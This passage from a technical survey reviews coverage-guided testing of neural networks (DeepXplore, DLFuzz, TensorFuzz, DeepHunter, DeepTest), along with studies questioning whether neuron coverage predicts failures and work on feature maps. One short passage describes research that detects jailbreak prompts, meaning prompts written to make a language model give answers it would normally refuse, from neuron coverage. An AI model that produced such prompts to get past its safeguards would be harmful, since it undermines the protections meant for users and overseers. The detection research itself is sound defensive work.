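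Differences between networks can also help to find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images, but a developer who suspects bad labels will rarely have a network trained on correct ones for comparison.

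### DLFuzz

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the gradient search to a single network. Its objective adds the network's confidence in the classes ranked just below its original answer (four by default) to the weighted outputs of ten chosen neurons, then subtracts the network's confidence in the original answer. DLFuzz uses a changed prediction as its oracle. If the network gives different answers for two images that look the same, at least one answer must be wrong, so nobody has to provide a label.

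This reasoning requires the changes to be too small to see, so DLFuzz keeps an image for further changes only if it is very close to the original and raises coverage by more than a threshold. The threshold falls over time because new coverage gets harder to find.

DLFuzz can choose the ten neurons that past tests activated most often, those they activated most rarely, those with the largest weights, or those whose output is near the threshold. All four methods raised coverage by similar amounts. Since the first two are opposites, the choice of neurons doesn't seem to matter much.

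In a comparison using 20 images per network, DLFuzz produced 339% more failures than DeepXplore on average, with 90% smaller changes to the images and about 3% higher coverage. It produced more failures partly because it can keep several failing versions of the same image, while DeepXplore moves on after the first. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore found 20 failures from 20 images and DLFuzz found 47.

### The fuzzing loop

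Fuzzing is a standard way to find bugs in ordinary software by feeding a program large numbers of randomly changed inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL keep any input that makes the program run new code, and use it as the starting point for more changes. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, and Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, brought the method to neural networks. Its basic loop is:

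```
pool = seeds
failures = empty
repeat until time runs out:
    pick an input x from the pool
    make a small random change to x, giving y
    if y is too different from its original seed, skip it
    run the network on y and record the neuron outputs
    if the oracle judges the answer wrong, add y to failures
    otherwise, if y raises coverage, add y to the pool
```

The four-neuron network from the earlier example has a threshold of 0.25, and the pool contains the two original inputs, which cover neurons 1, 2 and 3. The fuzzer picks the second input, an image of a 5, and rotates it slightly. The neuron outputs are now 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so neuron 4 passes the threshold for the first time and coverage rises from 3/4 to 4/4. The network still classifies the image as a 5, so the fuzzer adds the rotated image to the pool.

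In the next round, the fuzzer might darken the rotated image and get the answer "6", which it reports as a failure. But coverage is already at 100%, so the fuzzer can't add any more images to the pool. Every later test will be one of the same three images with a single change applied.

### Picking and changing inputs

TensorFuzz favours inputs that joined the pool recently, on the theory that they are more likely to lead to new coverage. An input's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each unit of time. DeepHunter favours the inputs it has used least, but gives the rest a minimum probability of being chosen. It works with batches of images because a network can process many at once. Within a batch, it makes more changes to images that are still far from the limit on how much they may change.

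Limiting how much an image can change involves a trade-off. Xie and colleagues note that small changes rarely cause failures, while large ones cause more but often leave the image meaningless. TensorFuzz adds random noise to images and can limit how far each pixel's value moves from the original seed. In text, it inserts, deletes or replaces one character at a time.

DeepHunter changes images in eight ways. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). DeepHunter applies at most one of the moving changes to an image over its whole history, because several could make it unrecognisable. When altering pixel values, it lets either a small share of pixels change by any amount or any number of pixels change by a limited amount. If the share were 2% and the limit 20% of the brightness range, a 784-pixel image of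 a digit could have 15 pixels completely replaced, or all of them changed by up to 50 of the 255 brightness levels.

### Coverage signals and oracles

DeepHunter can use neuron coverage, four of the DeepGauge criteria or a variant that counts the least active neurons in each layer. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours with each criterion, starting from 1,000 correctly classified images for each of the smaller networks. On LeNet-5, they got:

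| Criterion | Coverage at start | Coverage at end | Failing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 58.0% | 70.8% | 2,900 |
| k-multisection | 20.6% | 78.4% | 700 |
| Boundary | 0.3% | 11.3% | 3,100 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 19.2% | 3,300 |
| Top-k | 76.3% | 83.2% | 1,300 |
| Least active neurons | 24.6% | 30.5% | 3,200 |

k-multisection coverage rose the most and led to the fewest failures, and the same was true on LeNet-1 and LeNet-4. On the four larger networks, neuron coverage led to the fewest. A big rise in coverage is therefore no guarantee of many failures. The experiment also had no run without coverage guidance, so it can't show how many failures random changes would have found.

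TensorFuzz measures coverage using the outputs of a layer, usually the last or the one before it, instead of counting neurons. It stores these outputs as a list of numbers for each image. A new image counts as new coverage if its list is further than a set distance from every list already stored. If the distance is too small, almost every image counts as new and coverage no longer guides the search. If it is too large, the pool stops growing.

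Odena and Goodfellow did compare their tool, TensorFuzz, with random search. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce an invalid result, "not a number". TensorFuzz found such an error in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. In another test, they searched for inputs on which a network disagreed with a copy that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The two agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but for about 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz found a nearby input on which they disagreed, while random search again found none.

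This is the best evidence from the early tools that feedback helps, though it supports TensorFuzz's distance measure and not neuron coverage. Odena and Goodfellow describe the random search only briefly. If it always started from the original seeds while TensorFuzz built on its earlier changes, TensorFuzz's advantage may have come partly from making larger changes.

### DeepTest and the steering angle

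*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had done well in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks take camera images and return a steering angle. DeepTest changes the images with nine transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Its guided search applies two transformations at a time, keeps the changed image if neuron coverage rises, and tries the transformations that worked before trying others.

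The guided search raised coverage efficiently. On the image-processing part of Chauffeur, 100 original images covered 46% of neurons, and 7,000 versions, each with one transformation, together covered 75%. The guided search reached 88% with only 254 images.

For an oracle, Tian and colleagues assume that the right steering angle barely changes when it rains or the picture gets darker. They compare the network's angle for the changed image with the angle that a human driver chose for the original, and report a failure if:

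(human angle − network's angle)² > λ × the network's mean squared error on the original images

The number of reported failures depends heavily on the tolerance λ. With other settings fixed, DeepTest reported 39,690 failures at λ = 1, 6,339 at λ = 5 and 3,464 at λ = 10. Even λ = 5 may allow large errors. Steering angles run from −25 to 25 degrees, which Tian and colleagues rescale to between −1 and 1. If Chauffeur's reported error of 0.06 is on that scale, the network could be almost 14 degrees off at λ = 5 without failing.

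The assumption fails for large changes. If DeepTest rotates a picture by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may be quite different. Tian and colleagues therefore count failures from a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the transformed images stays close to its error on the originals. This removes unfair tests, but it can also hide real weaknesses. If a network steered badly on nearly every blurred image, the rule would discard all the failures from blurring.

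The researchers checked the 6,339 failures by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The test used recorded images, so none of these failures shows a car actually leaving the road.

### Nearby, repeated and unexplained failures

All of these tools make new tests by changing existing inputs. DLFuzz, DeepHunter and DeepTest have to keep the changes modest because their oracles are only valid if the right answer stays the same. DeepXplore's disagreement oracle and TensorFuzz's check for invalid numbers don't depend on this, so they allow larger, clearly visible changes. But if the seeds include no 7s with a bar through the stem, darker or noisier versions of them won't include any either.

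The search can also get stuck. When Xie and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide DeepHunter on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. From then on, the tool could only make single changes to images it already had, and it found no failures. It found at least 6,000 on the same network with each of the other five criteria.

Many of the failures that a search finds are alike. In DeepTest's results, 4,112 of the 6,339 failures came from one network, Rambo, in fog. These may well have a single cause, such as a lack of foggy images in training. With its most productive criterion, DeepHunter found 8,600 failing images on LeNet-1 from 1,000 seeds, or more than eight per seed. Xie and colleagues count them as unique because the images differ, but the number of different images is a poor measure of how many faults caused the failures.

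Coverage reports don't explain the failures either, as Zohdinasab and colleagues objected. DeepTest gives a clue because it records the transformation it used. Chauffeur failed 650 times in rain, compared with 64 for Epoch and 27 for Rambo, which suggests that Chauffeur needs work on handling rain. But a tester could record the transformations and learn this without measuring coverage.

### Later generators

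Later researchers have kept the loop but changed parts of it, including how it chooses seeds. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues describe tools that choose seeds from every class, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on a few. Other tools start with the images on which the network is least confident, since a small change is more likely to make the network misclassify them. In one study they cover, choosing seeds for both coverage and their chance of revealing errors made fuzzing more effective.

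Researchers have also developed new ways to choose changes. DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to plan a sequence of changes that will raise coverage. DeepEvolution evolves a population of changed images. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) targets many coverage goals at once. Work on new fuzzers continued in 2026 with *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*.

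Most of the surveyed tools still keep a new image only if it raises coverage, and many also require the image to stay within a set distance of its seed.

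## Testing whether neuron coverage predicts failures

Test generators designed to raise coverage find failures, but the early experiments rarely showed whether coverage helped find them. From 2019 onwards, several research groups tested the link directly, and most found it weak or absent when the goal is to find faults.

A coverage criterion that is useless for finding faults may still work well for judging how varied a set of tests is, or for noticing inputs unlike the training data.

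### What a fair test needs

Suppose a network gets 5% of images wrong. A random suite of 100 images will contain about 5 failures, and a random suite of 1,000 will contain about 50. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too, since adding tests never lowers most coverage scores. Coverage and failures will therefore rise together across suites of different sizes, even if they have no other connection, so a fair test compares suites of the same size.

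A test of whether neuron coverage predicts failures should include failures other than adversarial examples. Many experiments use only adversarial examples because an attack can generate any number of them with little effort. But an attack works by pushing a network's internal activity towards a wrong answer, so the attack itself may cause any unusual activity. Coverage might differ considerably for failures caused by unfamiliar handwriting or a foggy road.

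Finally, a fair test needs a comparison with random noise. An adversarial example is an altered copy of its seed that the network gets wrong. To separate the effect of the alteration from that of the failure, researchers can add a similar amount of random noise to other copies of the seed without changing the network's answer. If these copies raise coverage just as much, the increase comes from the alteration and not from the failure.

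Most studies meet only one or two of these conditions.

### Failures that add no coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised an early objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide the space of neuron outputs into regions. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural images were sparse in it. They concluded that coverage-guided tools had probably found failures because the tools were searching for adversarial examples, and that the high coverage was incidental.

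In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes an image's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. As they added PGD images to a test suite, five coverage scores rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the added images still included adversarial examples. They then modified the attack to limit the change in coverage as well, and it still succeeded almost every time on all eight networks.

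The number of top-k neuron patterns, by contrast, kept rising almost linearly. But it rose just as fast when Yan and colleagues added the unaltered seeds, so it measured little more than the number of images.

These results are a serious problem for using high coverage as a reason to stop testing, but less of a problem for using coverage to decide what to test next, because untested regions could still contain different failures.

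### Raising coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) controlled for suite size by building 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They used eight networks: four for reading digits, two for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and two for steering cars. They generated the images with PGD and another standard attack, adding a term to each that rewards spreading activity evenly across the neurons in a layer. Increasing the weight on this term generally raised neuron coverage.

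They judged each suite by three qualities:

- Defect detection was the share of images on which the attack succeeded.
- Naturalness came from two automatic scores that researchers use to rate artificially generated images.
- Output impartiality measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

The formula for impartiality is:

impartiality = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log C

Here pₖ is the share of images that the network puts in class k, and C is the number of classes. The result is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if the network puts every image in the same class.

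For each quality, the researchers calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage, using different networks, attacks and thresholds. They counted a correlation as support for coverage only if it was positive and at least 0.7:

| Quality | Correlations that supported coverage | Correlations in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
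| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Another experiment shows how the bias can arise. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8s. Real 8s activate more neurons than most other digits, so making an image look like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

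Adding the coverage term reduced defect detection. On average, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the term, 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. This shows that a generator can raise neuron coverage while making its tests worse. It doesn't show that high-coverage suites are worse in general, because almost any extra demand on an attack would make it less successful. The correlation cut-off of 0.7 is also strict, since a reliable correlation of 0.5 would still be useful to a tester.

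Two existing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, had similar problems. None of the correlations for DeepXplore strongly supported coverage, and only one did for DeepTest. Both tools also turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the right answer.

Maximising neuron coverage can leave cases untested even in an ideal network. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both gives 100% coverage of the pair, but the tester has not tried a stop sign on an empty road. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, but neuron coverage requires only that each neuron be active once.

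### Coverage, robustness and retraining

Developers often try to repair a network by adding failing inputs to its training data and retraining it. If high-coverage tests are better tests, retraining on them should also produce better networks.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each in three ways. They then retrained each network separately on the inputs produced by each attack, which gave another 75. For these networks, they calculated eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness. One measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's classification. The other is an upper limit on how much the network's output can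 change when its input changes by a given amount.

Dong and colleagues compared these numbers using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. If there are no ties, a value of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs agree and 40% disagree. They found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that raising coverage does not make a network more robust.

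Yan and colleagues retrained a network more gradually, in ten steps, adding 250 adversarial images that raised coverage to the training set at each step. Coverage grew, but none of their 11 measures of quality improved steadily. The rank correlations between coverage and quality ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, and most were close to zero. However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because coverage on the original training data was already above 98% for some criteria, and 2,500 images is a small addition to MNIST's 60,000.

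*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with four datasets and nine networks, and added a more direct comparison. The researchers altered images until a network misclassified them, then separated the failures that raised coverage from those that did not. If the failures that raise coverage are more valuable, retraining on them should give a better network than retraining on the others.

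Retraining on one group rather than the other made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 measures. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were equally useful, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. This is the most informative of the retraining experiments because both groups consisted entirely of failures. A small benefit is still possible, and one group may have been larger than the other because the procedure kept every image that qualified.

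Retraining did help against the kind of image used for it. Yan and colleagues report these accuracies for one network that reads house numbers, where DeepHunter is the coverage-guided fuzzer:

| Version of the network | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Retrained on DeepHunter images | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Trained on PGD images | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

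Training on PGD images did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, even when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values, as PGD does. So DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, which PGD lacks, cannot be the only reason the two tools expose different weaknesses.

PGD fooled seven of the eight networks in Yan and colleagues' study more often than DeepHunter did. But DeepHunter found failures that remained after PGD training, which is a point in favour of coverage-guided tools. Neither study ran DeepHunter with its coverage guidance switched off, so its random changes may explain this result rather than the guidance.

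Robustness after retraining is also an indirect measure of a test suite's quality, because a suite can reveal a real fault even if adding its images to the training data does not fix that fault.

### Coverage and input diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated how many faults a suite reveals by treating each of their groups of similar misclassified images as one fault. They compared equal-sized suites of natural images, which avoids two of the main problems with the other studies.

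They compared the coverage criteria with measures of how much the images themselves differ. The best of these was geometric diversity. A separate, already trained image network, VGG-16, describes each image as a list of numbers. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the diversity of the suite is a determinant:

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 for two identical images and 1 for two whose lists are at right angles. With more images, the determinant is the square of the volume that the lists span, so near-duplicates bring it close to 0.

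Geometric diversity correlated with the number of faults far more strongly than any coverage criterion did, and it took less time to compute. It also needs no access to the internals of the network under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that existing coverage criteria are not adequate for choosing natural inputs that reveal as many faults as possible.

Some of this advantage may come from the experiment's design. The researchers also used the features VGG-16 extracts from the images to group the failures into faults, so a test suite with diverse features will tend to include failures from more groups. Their retraining check is some evidence that the groups reflect real causes, but a comparison using planted faults would be more independent.

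### Findings in favour of coverage

Chen and colleagues (2020) reached a more positive view in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage: How Far Are We?* They compared older and newer criteria using three measures of test effectiveness and a varied set of networks, and found situations where coverage was useful. They also found that neuron-based and surprise-based criteria complement each other, so a tester may learn more from using both.

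Creators of newer criteria also report better results than with neuron coverage. According to *NPC*, neuron path coverage responds to natural errors as well as adversarial examples and correlates strongly with output impartiality. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with neural coverage (NLC) is good evidence that a criterion can guide a search towards more failing images, though not necessarily more faults.

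Coverage may also help detect unusual inputs. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Li and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. They found that jailbreak prompts produced clearly different neuron coverage from ordinary prompts, and they used the difference to build a detector.

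A jailbreak detector only needs coverage to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even if coverage doesn't predict faults in general. But many jailbreaks are long and strangely worded, so a difference in coverage could reflect their style. The most useful comparison would be with harmless prompts that are just as long and strangely worded.

### Errors and noise in language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on language models and includes the comparison with noise. It covers transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates how each token relates to the others. The paper lists six models, but the results tables name only three: BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). All three are small and old by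 2026 standards.

The researchers tested seven criteria, one of them at three thresholds and another at three values of k, for a total of 11 settings. With three models, that made 33 configurations for classification tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They counted NLC as two criteria, one that uses all the tests and one that skips any test that would lower the score, as Yuan and colleagues recommend.

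They also included causality-aware coverage, a criterion introduced in 2023. It treats the network as a graph and counts how many links between neurons the test suite provides statistical evidence for.

For each model, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that it classified correctly. They made 5,000 noisy copies that did not change the model's answers and 5,000 adversarial copies that made it answer wrongly. In one example, a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

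They then added either the noisy or the adversarial copies to the original texts. For models that, like Llama-2, generate text one token at a time, coverage rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Criterion | Rise from noisy copies | Rise from adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
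| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Strong activation coverage rose by 22.6 points on the adversarial copies and by nearly as much on the noisy copies. Testing only the adversarial copies would therefore have made the rise look like a large response to errors.

Ren and colleagues report 0.32% extra coverage from errors across all configurations, though their discussion also gives 0.28% and the differences in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. The effect is probably real, since adversarial copies raised coverage significantly more than noise in 16 of the 33 configurations. But it is far too small for a tester to tell from a rise in coverage whether new inputs contain errors.

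The table contains two possible exceptions. Neuron coverage rose about twice as much with errors as with noise, and causality-aware coverage rose about six times as much, though from a very low base. The gaps were much smaller on the other two types of transformer.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which may also have hidden some of the response to errors. If a neuron's output rises by 1 on a single misspelt word in a text of 100 tokens, its average rises by only 0.01. A criterion that used each neuron's highest output might separate errors from noise better, or it might react more strongly to both.

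### Diversity in language tests

Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small sample. One suite also had 5,000 texts, and the other had more. They expected coverage to be highest for the real texts, then the larger suite of copies, then the smaller one. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations, and in 18 of 22 when they used models that translate or summarise text.

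Comparing the two suites of copies is a weak test, because a larger suite has an advantage on most criteria. Comparing the real texts with the larger suite of copies matters more, and their table shows that the real texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 configurations. Two of the exceptions were ties on BERT, where coverage was already at or near 100%. Most of NLC's errors were in the order of the two suites of copies.

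In a second experiment, the researchers compared the coverage of three test suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts from two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. The increase from the first suite to the second again mostly reflects size, but the second and third suites were the same size, and the third had higher coverage in 31 configurations.

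This is solid evidence that coverage can distinguish a varied suite from a repetitive one. If the inputs are labelled, though, counting how many belong to each class is much simpler. Coverage could help when there are no labels yet, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to decide which texts people should label first.

### Finding errors in language models

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Starting with 1,000 texts, it replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until it had made 10,000 new texts. They compared random changes with searches that kept a new text for further changes if it raised coverage:

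| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 adversarial texts, which could easily be chance. All three criteria together added 456, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more than random changes found. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the results table supports 4.56.)

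As with TensorFuzz, part of the gain may have come from larger changes to the texts, because the guided search could build on texts it had already changed, while the random method worked from the initial texts. Comparing the guided search with a random search that kept the same number of altered texts would show how much coverage contributed.

The search with all three criteria took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and 7,702 seconds on translation and summarisation. The random method would need about 2,900 more texts to produce another 456 adversarial ones at the same success rate. Ren and colleagues give no running time for the random method, so it is unclear which method finds more errors per hour.

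### Why the studies disagree

The studies use "fault" to mean different things. Harel-Canada and colleagues count successful attacks, Dong and colleagues measure robustness, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues count groups of similar failures. In the dispute over NLC, Kim and colleagues counted faults they planted themselves. A suite of a thousand nearly identical failures would score very high if each successful attack counted, but very low if only groups did.

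Whether neuron coverage correlates positively or negatively with defect detection also depends on the network. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' results for PGD, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 had a correlation of 0.52 with defect detection on one CIFAR-10 network and −0.52 on one digit network.

The choice of settings can predetermine the result of a coverage experiment. At a threshold of 0.25, Ren and colleagues' original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so errors could not raise the score. At 0.75, the texts covered 83%, and the criterion could distinguish varied suites from repetitive ones.

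Similar experiments can give opposite results on different data. When Yuan and colleagues compared real photographs with a larger suite of noisy copies, the noisy copies scored higher on most of the older criteria. In Ren and colleagues' version with text, the real examples almost always scored higher on the same kinds of criteria. The networks, the type of noise and the averaging over tokens all differed, so it is unclear which of them caused the reversal. Anyone who wants to use coverage to measure diversity should first check, on their own network, that a varied suite scores higher than a larger suite of near-copies.

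## Choosing and measuring the features of a map

People have to choose the features of a feature map, whereas neuron coverage uses the neurons already in the network. If they leave out a feature that causes failures, the map will show the failures but not what they have in common.

### Rating inputs by hand

For DeepHyperion, Zohdinasab and colleagues developed a two-step method for choosing features. The first step is open coding. Human assessors look at sample inputs and what the system did with them, such as the digit it predicted or the path the car took. They name any property that seems to distinguish the inputs and rate each input on it, usually on a five-point scale. A digit with a very thick stroke might get +2 for boldness.

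The assessors begin with a small pilot in which two of them rate each input independently. They then meet to agree on what each feature means, discuss ratings that differ by more than one point and add any features they overlooked. After the meeting, one assessor per input is enough.

The second step is to find a metric, a formula a computer can use to measure the feature. The researchers tried several metrics on the rated inputs and calculated each one's Pearson correlation with the human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For each feature, they kept the metric with the highest correlation, as long as that correlation was statistically significant.

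### Features of digits

Three of the researchers rated 30 MNIST images in the pilot and another 600 after the meeting:

| Feature | Best metric | Agreement in pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Number of pixels brighter than 127 out of 255 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to the non-black pixels | none | 0.43 |
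| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves that make up the digit | 66% | 0.05 |

Rotation has no agreement figure because nobody suggested it until the meeting. The researchers dropped smoothness because the assessors disagreed about it and no metric matched their ratings.

Agreement is the share of images on which two ratings differed by at most one point. This is a lenient standard, since two people picking ratings at random from a five-point scale would agree 52% of the time. The 66% agreement for smoothness is not much higher.

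The significance test is also easy to pass. With 630 images, even a correlation of 0.08 would be significant, so the size of the correlation matters more. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that the metric accounts for, which is 81% for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and only 18% for rotation, so a digit that the map places among the most tilted may not look especially tilted to a person.

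The rotation metric may work better in practice than this suggests. The rated images included all ten digits, and a line fitted to an upright 7 will slope because of the digit's shape. In their experiments, the researchers started each map from images of a single digit, which removes most of that problem.

Rating an image took up to a minute, according to *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), which introduces DeepHyperion-CS, an improved version of the tool. The digit study needed 660 ratings, or at most 11 hours of work shared among three people, plus the time to hold the meeting and write the metrics.

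### Features of roads

For the self-driving system, four researchers rated 40 computer-generated roads in the pilot and another 400 afterwards. They agreed on three features:

| Feature | Best metric | Agreement in pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Complexity | Number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Orientation | Number of 10-degree compass sectors in which the road points | 89.5% | 0.66 |

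For DeepHyperion-CS, Zohdinasab and colleagues replaced the radius of the tightest bend with its inverse, the maximum curvature, because the radius varied widely among smooth roads, which rarely cause trouble. The correlation became −0.60, hardly any stronger than before. It is negative because roads with higher curvature are less smooth.

Suppose the tightest bends on four roads have radii of 10, 20, 100 and 200 metres. If each cell of the map covers 25 metres of radius, the two sharp bends share a cell, while the two gentle ones are four cells apart. Their curvatures are 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 per metre. If each cell covers 0.02 per metre, the gentle bends share a cell and the sharp ones are three cells apart. Both metrics rank the roads identically by sharpness, but curvature gives more of the map to the roads on which a car is likely to fail.

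### Structural and behavioural features

All seven features in the tables are structural, because they describe the digit or the road itself. The driving study also used two behavioural features, which describe what the car did. The standard deviation of the steering angle measures how much the system moves the wheel and is used as a proxy for passenger comfort. The car's mean lateral position, its average distance from the centre of its lane, is used as a proxy for safety. The researchers took both features from an earlier study of driving quality and do not report how either correlates with human ratings.

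A tester can measure a structural feature without running the system, and its value does not change when developers retrain the network. Measuring a behavioural feature requires a run, and the same road may move to another cell after retraining. Structural features are therefore more convenient for comparing two versions of a system or checking what a training set lacks.

Behavioural features can also overlap with the definition of failure. The car fails when its distance from the lane centre exceeds half the lane's width, so on roads where its mean lateral position is high, it is close to failing by definition. A developer learns little about the cause from a map that shows failures clustered on those roads. Plotting a behavioural feature against a structural one is more useful, because it can show which kinds of road make the car wander or steer erratically. The researchers tried these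 mixed maps as well as maps with two structural or two behavioural features.

### From values to cells

DeepHyperion turns each feature value into a whole number by multiplying it by a scaling factor α and rounding down:

cell number = ⌊α × feature value⌋

The tester sets α to the number of cells they want divided by the range of values they expect. If a feature runs from 0 to 2 and its axis has 100 cells, α is 50. A value of 1.37 then becomes 68.5, which rounds down to cell 68.

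The map starts empty and grows as the search finds new values. If the first input lands at (2, 3), the map has one cell. If the next lands at (5, 1), the map expands to cover 2 to 5 on one axis and 1 to 3 on the other, giving 4 × 3 = 12 cells, of which 2 are filled.

The scaling factor stays fixed during the search. Changing it would change which inputs share a cell, so the tool would have to store every input it had generated and choose the best one for each cell again.

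When the search ends, the tester can redraw the map at any size:

new cell number = ⌊grid size × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)⌋

To compare several tools, the researchers give each axis the same range on every map, from the lowest to the highest value found in any tool's runs. The number of filled cells therefore depends partly on the extremes. If one tool produces a single extremely bold digit, the boldness axis extends to include it, and the ordinary digits fall into fewer cells.

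### How fine to make the grid

A grid that is too coarse puts inputs the system handles in the same cell as inputs it fails on. If boldness had only two cells, "thin" and "bold", a network that fails only on the thinnest strokes would seem to have trouble with thin digits in general. As a rule of thumb, Zohdinasab and colleagues recommend more than 25 cells per axis, although their own experiments used up to 25.

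If the grid is too fine, nearly identical inputs land in different cells and look like different findings, while each cell receives too few inputs to estimate how often the system fails there. Some cells can never be filled. For example, the number of turns in a road is a whole number, so with α = 2 every odd-numbered cell on that axis stays empty however long the search runs.

Some combinations of features are impossible too. For example, a nearly straight road can't point in many directions. A map with half its cells filled may therefore be as full as it can get, so testers can't aim for 100% as they can with branch coverage.

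Adding a feature multiplies the number of cells. With 25 cells per axis, two features give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and four give 390,625. DeepHyperion can handle more than two axes, but it was tested on pairs of features to keep the maps easy to read. However, a map of boldness and rotation keeps one input per cell regardless of the input's discontinuity, so a failure caused by a broken stroke may seem to come from boldness or rotation.

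### Covering a latent space

Choosing features by hand requires people who can name and measure what matters. Several researchers instead learn the map's axes from data, usually with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes each variable towards a bell-shaped distribution. The space of all possible lists is called the latent space.

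*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed using this space as the thing to cover, and Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, developed and tested the idea. They divide each of d latent variables into k sections, with an equal share of the training images in each, and count the combinations that the tests reach:

coverage = combinations reached ÷ kᵈ

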